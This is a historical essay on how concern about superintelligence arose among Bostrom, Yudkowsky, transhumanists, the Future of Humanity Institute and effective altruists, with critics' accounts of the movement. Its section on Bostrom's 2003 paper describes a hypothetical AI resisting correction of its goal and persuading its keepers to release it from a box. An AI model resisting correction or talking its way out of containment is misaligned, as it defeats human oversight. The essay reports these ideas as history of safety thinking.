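### Why Bostrom wanted superintelligence early

In the same paper, Bostrom argued that people should try to reach superintelligence early. He thought bans on profitable technologies would probably fail, since one country or laboratory could break them. But he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against other dangers. He called this differential technological development.

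Bostrom argued, as he also did in the FAQ, that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. He reasoned that a superintelligence could advise on policy and quickly design defences against hostile nanotechnology, and that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose superintelligence and nanotechnology each have a 20% chance of destroying humanity, but a superintelligence that turned out well would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5%. If superintelligence comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

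The argument is weak where it assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra years let researchers cut its risk from 20% to 5%, putting nanotechnology first also gives 76%, and the advantage of hurrying disappears. Bostrom did not discuss this possibility in the paper, though he had raised it in 1998. He did allow one exception, which is that nanotechnology might have to come first if it is important for the first superintelligence to be an uploaded human mind, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

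### From Palo Alto to the journal

Bostrom first presented the paper in April 2001 to a special-interest group at the Foresight Institute's gathering for its senior associates in Palo Alto. On 12 May he sent the Extropians' list a link to what he called a presentable version, with a spoiler warning for anyone going to Transvision, a transhumanist conference in Berlin where he planned to present it again. He also offered it to Foresight's website. There, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wondered whether it could become a white paper for the institute and pointed out that he had paid particular attention to nanotechnology. In 2002 it appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the transhumanist journal he had helped to create.

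All these audiences were already interested in radical technology. But Bostrom did face some academic scrutiny, since the journal's anonymous referees read the paper and he was by then teaching in Yale's philosophy department.

### Whom Bostrom thanked and cited

Bostrom named nineteen people in the acknowledgements to *Existential Risks*. Two of them, Hanson and Brian Atkins, have clear ties to the network or its forerunners. Atkins had co-founded the Singularity Institute the year before. Three others worked on related subjects. Robert Freitas and Mark Gubrud wrote about the dangers of nanotechnology, and Milan Cirkovic had written a paper on cosmology with Bostrom.

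Four came from elsewhere: Joy, Singer, the Yale philosopher Keith DeRose, and the philosopher John Leslie, who had published a book on human extinction in 1996. Yudkowsky is not among the nineteen, and the remaining ten are harder to place from the acknowledgements alone.

Some of the people Bostrom thanked disagreed with him. Hanson doubted that one machine could get far ahead of the others, and Joy wanted people to give up the technologies that Bostrom thought nobody could successfully ban. Bostrom thanked Joy and Singer only for discussions and did not record what they discussed.

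The sources among the 104 references vary by subject. For probability and decision theory, Bostrom cited academic philosophers such as David Lewis and Richard Jeffrey. For asteroids, viruses and particle accelerators, he mostly cited scientists. For superintelligence, he relied on eight works: three by Moravec, one by Kurzweil, one by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, one by Bostrom himself, Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI 0.9* and a discussion organised by Hanson. All eight came from transhumanists or from authors whom transhumanists had adopted.

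Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* shows how a conversation among transhumanists could become an academic reference. Hanson invited 34 people, including Bostrom, to comment on Vinge's ideas. Thirteen did, and Vinge and others then debated them for two weeks in September 1998 on the Extropians' list. Bostrom cited the discussion in two of his papers.

Bostrom also knew of academics outside these circles who worried about robots taking over. In a footnote he cited Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, and a conference paper by Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex for the idea that humans might lose a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability. He considered this extremely unlikely and apparently did not take his own scenario from them.

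### Two papers from 2003

By 2003 Bostrom was at Oxford. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) was his fullest treatment of AI up to that point, and it took up six pages of a volume from a cybernetics institute. He argued that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and well-meaning programmers could produce such a machine through a big mistake in its goal system. The machine would then turn the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories.

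People could not count on correcting the mistake afterwards. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will expect to make fewer if it lets anyone change that goal, so it will resist. Locking it in a computer with only a text screen might not help, because it could persuade its keepers to release it. As preliminary evidence, Bostrom cited an experiment by Yudkowsky, who played the machine and tried to talk a volunteer into letting him out.

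The same stability would be an advantage if the designers got the goal right. A true friend does not want to become someone who will hurt you, and a machine whose top goal is friendliness would likewise have no reason to give that goal up. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for the idea of making friendliness the top goal. He concluded, for the same reason as in *Existential Risks*, that the total risk would probably be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Bostrom now describes this paper on his website as "Some cursory notes; not very in-depth".

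*Astronomical Waste* is the most academic of the four. It is about how much good is lost by delaying the settlement of space. Bostrom (2003) assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has 10¹³ stars. He estimated that a civilisation could get 10⁴² operations a second from each star, and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷. That is enough for 10³⁸ minds at a time, so each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ possible lives, or 10²⁹ every second. Even if people could live only in biological bodies, with ten billion around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

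Bostrom used these numbers to argue for safety over speed, although they seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of existential disaster by one percentage point. A utilitarian who cares only about people who already exist, or who will exist anyway, has more reason to hurry, because people alive now may die of old age before the benefits arrive.

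Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* never names AI as a danger. It mentions computers as places where minds could live, and a technological singularity as something that might let people now alive benefit from settling space. Its argument gives a reason to care about any threat of extinction, so a reader could accept all of it and worry only about asteroids. Showing that AI is such a threat takes a separate argument.

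Bostrom's call for haste in one paper is compatible with his call for safety in the other, because he thought that developing superintelligence soon would lower the total risk. If he was wrong about that, the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* would favour delay.

### Did Bostrom and Yudkowsky reach the argument separately?

Bostrom wrote about the worry before Yudkowsky did. His message on malicious superintelligence dates from September 1996 and his draft paper from December 1997. Yudkowsky was still arguing the other side in the following two years. Their clearest exchange took place on the Extropians' list over four days in December 1998.

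Yudkowsky had argued that nobody knows what objective morality requires, and that people should therefore bring about the Singularity and leave moral questions to the superintelligences. On 4 December Bostrom replied that people do know some simple moral truths, such as that torturing innocent people for a little fun is wrong. He thought people should postpone the Singularity by a year if doing so would dramatically raise everyone's chances of surviving it.

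Two days later Yudkowsky (1998) quoted Bostrom's next objection, that a superintelligence might recognise what is good and still not want to do it. Bostrom wanted its makers to build in strong moral drives, preferably ones that gave great weight to human survival. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined a definition so rigid that the machine kept people alive for ever in unbearable boredom and would not let them change. He thought small errors in a machine's first values might grow until they produced a hell, so programmers should tell it to look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set.

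Bostrom (1998) answered on 7 December that people had to define a moral system that values human survival and give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if people got it wrong, Bostrom admitted that they might be doomed. He suggested safeguards, such as a clause that let humans overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. He also hoped to write a paper over Christmas on how to control a superintelligence, but *Ethical Issues* was the first of the four papers to discuss the question at any length.

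In 1998, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were each using half of the later case for alarm about AI to argue against the other. Bostrom saw that intelligence does not guarantee good motives, so somebody has to choose them, while Yudkowsky saw that people who try to write down good motives may get them disastrously wrong. Together, these claims make AI alignment both necessary and difficult.

Bostrom argued his side again in March 1999. Billy Brown could not imagine a superintelligence caring about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied that if the superintelligence would be even slightly better off with our atoms, we could all be dead, unless someone had made sure it was ethical. Yudkowsky later popularized a very similar remark about atoms.

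Yudkowsky's change of mind began around 2000, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the last step to 2003. He had therefore heard the argument from Bostrom at least a year before he started to accept it, though this does not show that Bostrom persuaded him.

By 2001 ideas were also moving from Yudkowsky to Bostrom. On 30 April, twelve days before *Existential Risks* went out to the list, Yudkowsky used the word "existential" for such risks and asked Bostrom whether the paper was out yet. He was attacking Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies. In his example, Joy would reject a 20% risk of extinction for a plan with a 1% chance of removing the risk and a 99% chance of raising it to 60%. The plan's average risk is 59.4%, almost three times as high. Yudkowsky also argued that people should develop Friendly AI before nanotechnology, for much the same reason Bostrom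 gave in his paper.

Yudkowsky may have been the source of that argument. In March 1999 he already wanted some form of transhuman intelligence to arrive before a war fought with nanotechnology. Bostrom had been more cautious in the exchange of December 1998. He said then that the best timing would depend on circumstances, including the state of nanotechnology, and that people should take as many precautions as they had time for. By 2003 Bostrom wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. But nanotechnology was a common subject on the list, and each man could have worked out the argument on his own.

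Bostrom's vocabulary changed too. In 1998 he wrote about "moral drives". In *Existential Risks* he wrote about a subgoal mistakenly promoted to a "supergoal" and referred readers to Yudkowsky for further analysis, and in *Ethical Issues* he adopted "friendliness". It is less clear who came up with the paperclip example. The revision history of the Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* page shows that editors first traced it to conversations between the two men in about 2003, then to a mention by Yudkowsky on the Extropians' list. *Ethical Issues* also came out in 2003, so the dates are too close to show whose idea it was.

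Much of their contact is also missing from the public archive. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book about people who work to prevent global disasters, Ough (2025) writes that Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom. The list's messages from before 1996 are lost, and nobody recorded the informal conversations at Foresight gatherings.

The surviving messages show that Bostrom was worried before Yudkowsky began giving warnings, so he did not get the worry from them. But his earliest known statement comes from a discussion in which Clemmensen, More and Sandberg were already talking about dangerous machines, and he may have brought the worry to the list or picked it up there. A historian should therefore not count Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's worries as two separate discoveries.

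### Placing a paper and placing its author

By 2003 Bostrom had seven years of ties to transhumanists, and he later formed many more with rationalists and effective altruists. A paper's ties, however, are mostly fixed when it is published. An author can belong to a network even if one of his papers has other origins and other readers, so each of the four papers needs to be judged separately.

| Paper | Where it appeared | Whom Bostrom thanked by name | Works by Yudkowsky cited |
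|---|---|---|---|
| *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | *International Journal of Futures Studies*, 1998 | Finney, Hanson, Feynman, Sandberg, McCluskey | None in the 1997 version |
| *Existential Risks* | *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, 2002 | Nineteen people, including Atkins, Hanson, Leslie and Joy | One |
| *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Cybernetics institute's volume, 2003 | Nobody | Two |
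| *Astronomical Waste* | *Utilitas*, 2003 | Broome, Cirkovic, Crisp, Hanson, Lenman | None |

Hanson is the only person Bostrom thanked in all three papers that have acknowledgements. Bostrom didn't thank Yudkowsky in any of them, although he cited him in the two papers that discuss dangerous machines the most.

*Existential Risks* has the best claim to belong to the transhumanist milieu, because its first audiences and its journal were part of it. *Ethical Issues* appeared outside that milieu, but all ten of its references are to Bostrom or to writers in or near transhumanism, and none is to an academic ethicist. The evidence for *Astronomical Waste* is mixed. Bostrom published it in a philosophy journal, with funding from the British Academy, and thanked the moral philosophers John Broome, Roger Crisp and James Lenman. Yet the only moral philosopher he cited, apart from himself, was Richard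 Brandt, and he again relied on Drexler, Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge for the future of technology.

Effective altruists later made *Astronomical Waste* one of their central texts and adapted it to their own main concern, human extinction. Its title became a stock phrase. Several writers quoted on the EA Forum's *astronomical waste* page use it for what would be lost if humanity went extinct, whereas Bostrom had meant what is lost through delay.

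Effective altruism did not exist as a movement in 2003, so effective altruists' later use of Bostrom's paper from that year does not make it part of the movement. Their use shows that the movement drew on his work, which supports calling the early papers precursors.

A historian who prefers the middle edge therefore needs a better reason to include the papers than their later fame. The best is that Bostrom was already exchanging arguments about AI with Yudkowsky, Hanson and Atkins when he wrote them. That reason is strong for *Existential Risks* and *Ethical Issues*. It is weaker for *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, in which AI risk is a side issue, and weakest for *Astronomical Waste*, which does not warn about AI. With the narrow edge, all four papers fall outside and Bostrom's warnings count as independent of the network, even though a founder of the blogs that define that edge had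 by then been arguing with him about superintelligence for years.

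## Was the Future of Humanity Institute part of the network in 2005?

Bostrom's postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford ended in 2005. That year he founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute with money from a computing entrepreneur and became its director. The institute is hard to classify because its money, its first researchers and its programme came from different places.

### James Martin's gift

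James Martin had made his fortune in information technology and written more than 100 books, including a Pulitzer-nominated one on how computers would change society. In June 2005 he gave Oxford £60 million for an interdisciplinary school to help researchers think imaginatively about future threats and opportunities. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) gave global warming and shorter working hours as examples. According to the Lifeboat Foundation (2007), Martin had already founded an Institute for Science and Civilization at the university in 2004, so he was funding work on the future before Bostrom's institute existed.

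Some of Martin's views were close to Bostrom's. In CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, he warned of risks that "could threaten the future of humanity itself". In *The 17 Great Challenges of the Twenty-First Century*, Martin (2007) wrote that control of evolution had largely passed from nature to humans and urged caution, but neither this statement nor the earlier warning is about AI.

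Bostrom heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, an Oxford philosopher who shared his interest in human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's minds and bodies. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. Former staff also say that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a donor dinner and won him over by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) treats this account as second-hand, since Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which and Martin died in 2013.

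The institute got only a small part of the gift. Sandberg puts Martin's initial grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or about 2% of the £60 million. The first grant paid for a few people for three years. Martin took a special interest in the institute and spoke up for it on his visits to Oxford, but his school also supported research on infectious diseases and the environment. Judged by its funding, the institute was outside the network in 2005 wherever the edge is drawn, unless Martin counts as a transhumanist. His liking for Bostrom's ideas is weak evidence that he was one.

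### A director and a web page

In 2005, Bostrom was effectively the institute's only researcher. Sandberg interviewed in July and started work the following January, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists no researcher before him except Bostrom. A test of staff backgrounds in the founding year therefore covers only Bostrom and the one person he had chosen to hire, both of whom had been regulars on the Extropians' mailing list.

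Bostrom also kept his transhumanist posts. In a newsletter sent at the end of October, IEET (2005) introduced him as one of its two founders. In the same newsletter, Hughes thanked a new assistant for working through three years of unfinished work for the World Transhumanist Association. The institute's own website had gone up that month.

The Future of Humanity Institute listed four research programmes on an early version of its web page. Two were about enhancement. One of these was about how science could improve people's thinking, health, mood and reproductive choices, and the other was about what different cultures thought of such changes. Another programme was on global catastrophic risks, and the last was on the effects of future technologies.

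AI appeared once, in the last programme, in a question about how "molecular manufacturing or artificial intelligence" would influence the human future. Bostrom had ranked AI high among catastrophic risks in 2002, but he did not mention it under that heading here, which probably means little because he named no other threat there either. Still, a reader of the page in 2005 would have taken the institute for a centre on human enhancement with an interest in disasters, and would have had no reason to think AI was its main concern.

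### The first researchers and their work

The institute grew during 2006, mostly by hiring philosophers.

| Researcher | Started | Main subject | Known earlier tie to transhumanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | 2005 | Existential risk and human enhancement | Co-founded the World Transhumanist Association |
| Anders Sandberg | January 2006 | Cognitive enhancement and brain emulation | Extropians' list; co-wrote the Transhumanist Declaration |
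| Rebecca Roache | 2006 | Ethics of human enhancement and new technology | None |
| Rafaela Hillerbrand | December 2006 | Decisions under risk and uncertainty | None |
| Nicholas Shackel | December 2006 | Theoretical ethics | None |

The dates come from Timelines Wiki. Sandberg counts only three salaried researchers besides the director in these years, so the four may not all have been on the payroll at once.

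Bostrom could not hire whomever he wanted. Members of other faculties sat on the appointment panels, and candidates had to be able to publish work that ordinary academics would understand. With fewer constraints he might have hired more people from the transhumanist lists, so the mixed backgrounds in the table reflect Oxford's preferences as well as his own.

Enhancement took up the largest share of the institute's work. The European Union funded its first major project, ENHANCE, from 2006 to 2008, and the institute's part was to study the ethics of improving people's thinking. Sandberg recalls that the researchers produced what the grant required while trying to protect time for the questions that interested them more. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute published 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters. He thinks a fair amount of this output served the grants,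 so a count of publications would overstate how much the institute's members cared about enhancement.

In his speech at the institute's welcome event, Bostrom named two lines of work besides enhancement: catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying big questions. The clearest example of the methods is a paper on risks that experts calculate to be tiny, by Hillerbrand, Sandberg and Toby Ord, who was also associated with the institute. Suppose, for illustration, that physicists calculate a one in a billion chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth. Suppose also that their argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a mistake, and that if it does, the true risk is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a mistake alone then contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the figure the physicists calculated. In such cases, checking the argument is more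 useful than refining the estimate.

Sandberg gives two accounts of how much AI mattered at the institute. In one passage he calls it a major focus from the earliest days, at first mostly as a possible way to amplify human abilities. In another he writes that members had discussed the dangers of AI for years, but that the topic was not yet a core part of their academic research.

The institute's output fits the second account better. *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports* includes three reports from 2008: a survey of risk estimates, the record of a policy workshop, and a 130-page plan for copying human brains into computers. Stuart Armstrong's "Utility Indifference" (2010) describes a way to stop an AI from caring whether a particular event happens. The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired Armstrong that year as its first technical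 AI safety researcher. By then Bostrom had been working for two years on a book about existential risk, and the chapter on AI had outgrown the rest.

### How the institute sponsored a blog

Hanson wrote the first two posts on *Overcoming Bias*, both dated 20 November 2006, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias*. Hal Finney and Bostrom posted the next day. The organisers introduced the forum as "brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute", but added that neither the institute nor the university endorsed the views in it. People who wanted to write for the blog had to send an essay to Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, who chose the writers.

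Hanson recalls becoming a research associate of the institute at about the same time. On the middle edge, he therefore entered the network around then, whether his entry is dated from the institute or the blog.

An early list of 21 contributors includes Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache and Shackel, which is everyone in the table above except Hillerbrand. Yudkowsky, Finney and a few others came from the transhumanist lists. The contributors also included academics, such as the economist Justin Wolfers, who belonged to neither group. People on the list did not have to post.

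At least one blogger at the time already saw the future rationalists, the institute and the transhumanists as one circle. Three days after the blog began, that blogger announced it in a post titled *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), which named Hanson, Bostrom, Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky and called the new forum part of the Oxford institute.

The sponsorship made sense for an institute that wanted better ways of thinking about uncertain questions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had also linked bias and catastrophe before the blog existed. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky 2006), a draft dated 31 August 2006, was a chapter for a book that Bostrom was editing. Yudkowsky reasoned that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if people do destroy it, they will probably do so by mistake, which makes errors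 in judging risks a matter of survival.

Even by the narrow definition, therefore, the institute took part in the network from November 2006, about 17 months after Martin's gift. It also sponsored LessWrong in 2009, though its staff contributed little to the site directly.

Day to day, the institute was still mostly an Oxford philosophy group. It shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and in October 2006 it held a joint party with Savulescu's research programme to thank the people who had helped both get started. The *BEP Newsletter* (2006) of the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences also reports that Bostrom, Roache and Shackel attended a weekly reading group on a forthcoming book by the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Bostrom and Sandberg lodged in Parfit's house.

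### Yudkowsky's chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*

In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book that Bostrom had been editing with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote the foreword, and the chapters covered dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. The Future of Humanity Institute described global catastrophic risks as one of its four linked research programmes, as it had in 2005.

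Yudkowsky wrote two of the chapters, the one on biases and "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in which he warned readers not to assume that an AI would have humanlike motives. He had no academic post, and his draft of the chapter on biases gave his affiliation as the Singularity Institute.

Bostrom and Ćirković chose Yudkowsky to write about AI, though Bostrom could have done it himself or asked a computer scientist. Their choice put the Singularity Institute's case in a university press book, next to chapters on dangers that scientists already took seriously. Someone who began to worry about AI after reading the volume in 2008 got that worry from the network. This is true on the narrow edge as well as the middle one, because Yudkowsky had by then been writing for Overcoming Bias for well over a year.

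The institute also held a conference on catastrophic risks that July, with AI as one topic among several. Yudkowsky gave a talk called "Rationally Considering the End of the World", and Martin and Hughes attended.

### Toby Ord and effective altruism

In his book chapter, Ough calls Ord one of Bostrom's first selections for the institute. Ord was a research associate at first, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute*, but he had already worked with Bostrom by July 2006, when they published a paper on the reversal test. If someone objects to making people cleverer, Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be good to make people less clever. Someone who rejects both changes should be able to explain why the present level is best, and if they cannot, they may be attached to the way things are.

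Ord had therefore worked with Bostrom for at least three years when he launched Giving What We Can in 2009. But their joint paper was about enhancement, and Ord came to charity through Singer's arguments and through research on which health programmes do the most good for the money. The society was not a project of the institute. Ord linked the two bodies from the start, but that does not show that the institute's ideas led him to found the society.

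When Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, its staff posted a statement online that included effective altruism among the ideas whose "germination" the institute had been involved in. The institute had reason to be generous about its own legacy, and Sandberg is more measured in the final report. He credits Ord and MacAskill with bringing the movement's strands together in Oxford, and describes influence in both directions. He says effective altruists took up existential risk and the study of how present actions affect the distant future, while the institute's researchers learned from them to choose topics where their work would make the greatest difference.

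The second half of that exchange is less certain than the first. In 2005 the institute's web page already promised to look for points where "a moderate investment of resources could bring enormous benefits", and asked whether there were cost-effective ways to reduce catastrophic risks. In April 2006 Bostrom wrote that the institute would concentrate on questions where new insights would bring the greatest benefit. Effective altruists did not introduce this approach to the institute, though they may have made it more systematic.

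Effective altruists' money arrived much later. Up to 2016, the Oxford Martin School supplied about 60% of the institute's funding, the insurance company Amlin 20% and private donors 20%. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million in 2018. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) reports that the second gift was the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. A historian who knows the institute from those years could easily assume that effective altruists had always funded it.

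### What kind of organisation was it?

The plainest description is a university institute with an outside donor. Martin's money, the European grant and the appointment panels all support it. Oxford also entered the institute's research in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), Britain's national assessment of universities. The REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* lists a 2005 *Nature* paper by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark on how likely a natural doomsday is. But the description is weaker because nobody at Oxford had asked for such an institute. Bostrom brought the questions with him, having worked out many of them among transhumanists.

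For that reason, critics such as Gleiberman see the institute as the academic arm of transhumanism. Events in 2006 give them good evidence. In May, Bostrom was on the programme of the Singularity Summit at Stanford with Yudkowsky, Max More and the investor Peter Thiel, according to the announcement *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. In August, he attended TransVision, the World Transhumanist Association's conference in Helsinki, where Smith (2006), in *The modern make-over*, interviewed him for *Nature*'s news service as director of the Oxford institute. But "arm" implies control, and no transhumanist organisation paid for the institute, appointed its staff or could have closed it. Three of its first five researchers had no known tie to the movement.

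A historian could also call the institute a host of the rationalists and effective altruists, and a partial source of both movements. Its sponsorship of Overcoming Bias supports this strongly, and Ord's career supports it fairly well. But all the evidence that it hosted either movement dates from November 2006 or later, so we can't use it to determine what the institute was in 2005. The word "host" also fits Oxford better than the institute, because the university would have continued without Bostrom and Sandberg, as George Mason would without Hanson, while the institute probably would not have.

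The institute in 2005 is best described as a programme designed by a transhumanist, housed at Oxford and funded by Martin. It falls outside the network's narrow boundary at its founding and comes inside during its second year. The middle boundary includes it from the first day because of Bostrom's earlier exchanges with Yudkowsky and Hanson.

### Who could have got the worry from whom?

If effective altruism grew partly out of the institute, the institute cannot have taken its original concern about AI from effective altruism. Bostrom had been writing about dangerous superintelligence since 1996, before the movement existed. He and the institute therefore clearly meet the definition of independent arrival with respect to effective altruism.

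Treating the institute and the movement as independent sources of the same warning is a mistake, because it confuses which came first with whether they are connected. Suppose a careful thinker is four times as likely to become worried about AI if the danger is real as if it is not. If two such thinkers become worried separately, the odds that the danger is real rise 16-fold. If one simply took the worry from the other, the odds rise only fourfold, regardless of which had it first.

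Effective altruists did not simply copy the concern about AI, so the right figure lies somewhere in between. Karnofsky doubted in 2010 that the Singularity Institute was a good place to donate. *Superintelligence*, which had grown out of Bostrom's chapter, later helped to change his mind about AI, and Open Philanthropy then became the Future of Humanity Institute's most important funder. Its grants show that a sceptic was persuaded, not that he discovered the danger independently.

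Bostrom and the rationalists influenced each other's worry about AI. By the time Bostrom published Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in 2008, the two had been exchanging arguments for almost ten years, and each man's case for alarm included much of the other's.

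## Where have historians, critics and insiders drawn the edge?

Almost every published account of AI risk puts Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the same circle, but the accounts differ on who else belongs there. Some critics include the transhumanists of the 1980s and the heads of today's AI companies. Some historians start with Alan Turing and hardly use the idea of a circle to explain events before 2000.

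### Seven ideologies in one acronym

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres draw the widest edge. In 2024 they published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmists want humans to merge with technology and remake the universe. Longtermists think the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.) DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, summarises their argument that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century.

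In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres had already explained who falls inside the edge. The evidence is mostly that each ideology grew out of earlier ones, that the same individuals shaped several of them, and that their communities always shared members. Torres compares the ideologies to suburbs that have sprawled into one another until nobody can find the borders. Extropianism is mostly defunct, but Torres keeps it in the acronym because it passed its values on.

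Torres gives two definitions of a TESCREAList, and the second is much broader. Early in the article, the term means someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies in the bundle. Later it means anyone "linked to more than one" of them, and the examples are Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the convicted crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Of the 128 possible combinations of the ideologies, 120 include at least two and only 64 include at least four.

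The looser definition has odd results. Torres calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variations of transhumanism, so every Extropian automatically has two links. Hanson qualifies through a mailing list and a blog, regardless of what he calls himself. James Hughes ran the World Transhumanist Association, but he is harder to classify because he opposed the Extropians' politics and compared the Singularity to the Rapture.

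This boundary also includes people who disagree completely about the danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter, thinks doom very unlikely and considers developing AI a moral obligation. Torres argues that Andreessen and Yudkowsky both expect technology to deliver a utopia, but differ over whether AGI will wreck it. That may well be true, but it means that knowing someone is a TESCREAList is little help in predicting whether they are alarmed. A critic who thinks the alarm spread through one social circle needs to define that circle more narrowly.

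Two parts of Torres's account in Truthdig fit the record badly. Torres writes that some people began to worry as AGI came closer, but Clemmensen and Bostrom were describing human extinction on the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when nobody was close to AGI. Torres also suggests that effective altruism is what happens when rationalists turn to ethics, but Toby Ord came to it through Singer and global poverty, and GiveWell was founded two years before LessWrong.

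Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" on the grounds that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the first effective altruists. A founder's history is a reasonable place to start but weak evidence about a company. By the same reasoning, Bostrom's past would make the Future of Humanity Institute a transhumanist organisation, regardless of who else worked there.

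### Shared premises and separate beliefs

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts a good part of this, agreeing that Yudkowsky and Andreessen argue from common assumptions. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from ours should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equality before the law.

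Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it, and treats anyone who holds one of the seven ideas as holding the rest. An effective altruist can accept the case for worrying about AI but reject transhumanism. People in these movements talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument past a certain point, and they differ on where to stop. Some take AI risk seriously but deny that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Others work to prevent engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary for malaria nets.

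This is a strong objection to using the bundle to infer what a particular person thinks. It is weaker against the looser definition, which requires only links, and Torres does say that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views. Globaia, which has turned the 2024 paper's affiliations into a dataset, gives a similar warning and notes that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

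Brennan's distinction is more useful for the history of AI risk than either side's label, because someone can pick up a worry from a conversation without accepting its premises. Historians therefore have to find out who took part in the conversation, and a list of seven ideologies doesn't help much with that.

Hughes objects to the acronym TESCREAL from the transhumanist left. He and the researcher Eli Sennesh wrote an essay against it, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", and later discussed what they think is wrong with it in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They share some of the critics' complaints about these philosophies and the technology elite. But they argue that each philosophy has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore, and that condemning all seven together discourages the left from thinking about the future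 at all.

Hughes's own career supports the point about progressive wings. The charge of conspiracy thinking is less fair, because the overlaps Torres describes are public and anyone can check many of them in the mailing-list archives. The main weakness is what Torres infers from them.

### Effective altruism as transhumanism renamed

Gleiberman goes back almost as far as Torres but concentrates on effective altruism, which she calls "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, transhumanists recast their programme as humanitarian work, partly by presenting their technologies as life-saving. Aubrey de Grey argued in 2006 that ageing kills more than 100,000 people a day, and that research on curing it deserved most of the available effort even if the alternative was feeding the starving. Transhumanists also stressed extinction, which Gleiberman thinks worked better because it answered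 the charge of naive optimism. Effective altruists, she says, then attracted newcomers with malaria nets and led them on to AI and the far future.

Her main evidence is that the goals stayed the same. She lists superintelligence, space settlement, human enhancement, prediction markets, cryptocurrencies and charter cities as things that transhumanists wanted around 2000 and longtermists want now. She invites readers to compare the Extropians' stated aims with the projects of the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body. She also shows that people who warned about AI still wanted it. Bostrom said in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence. Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it.

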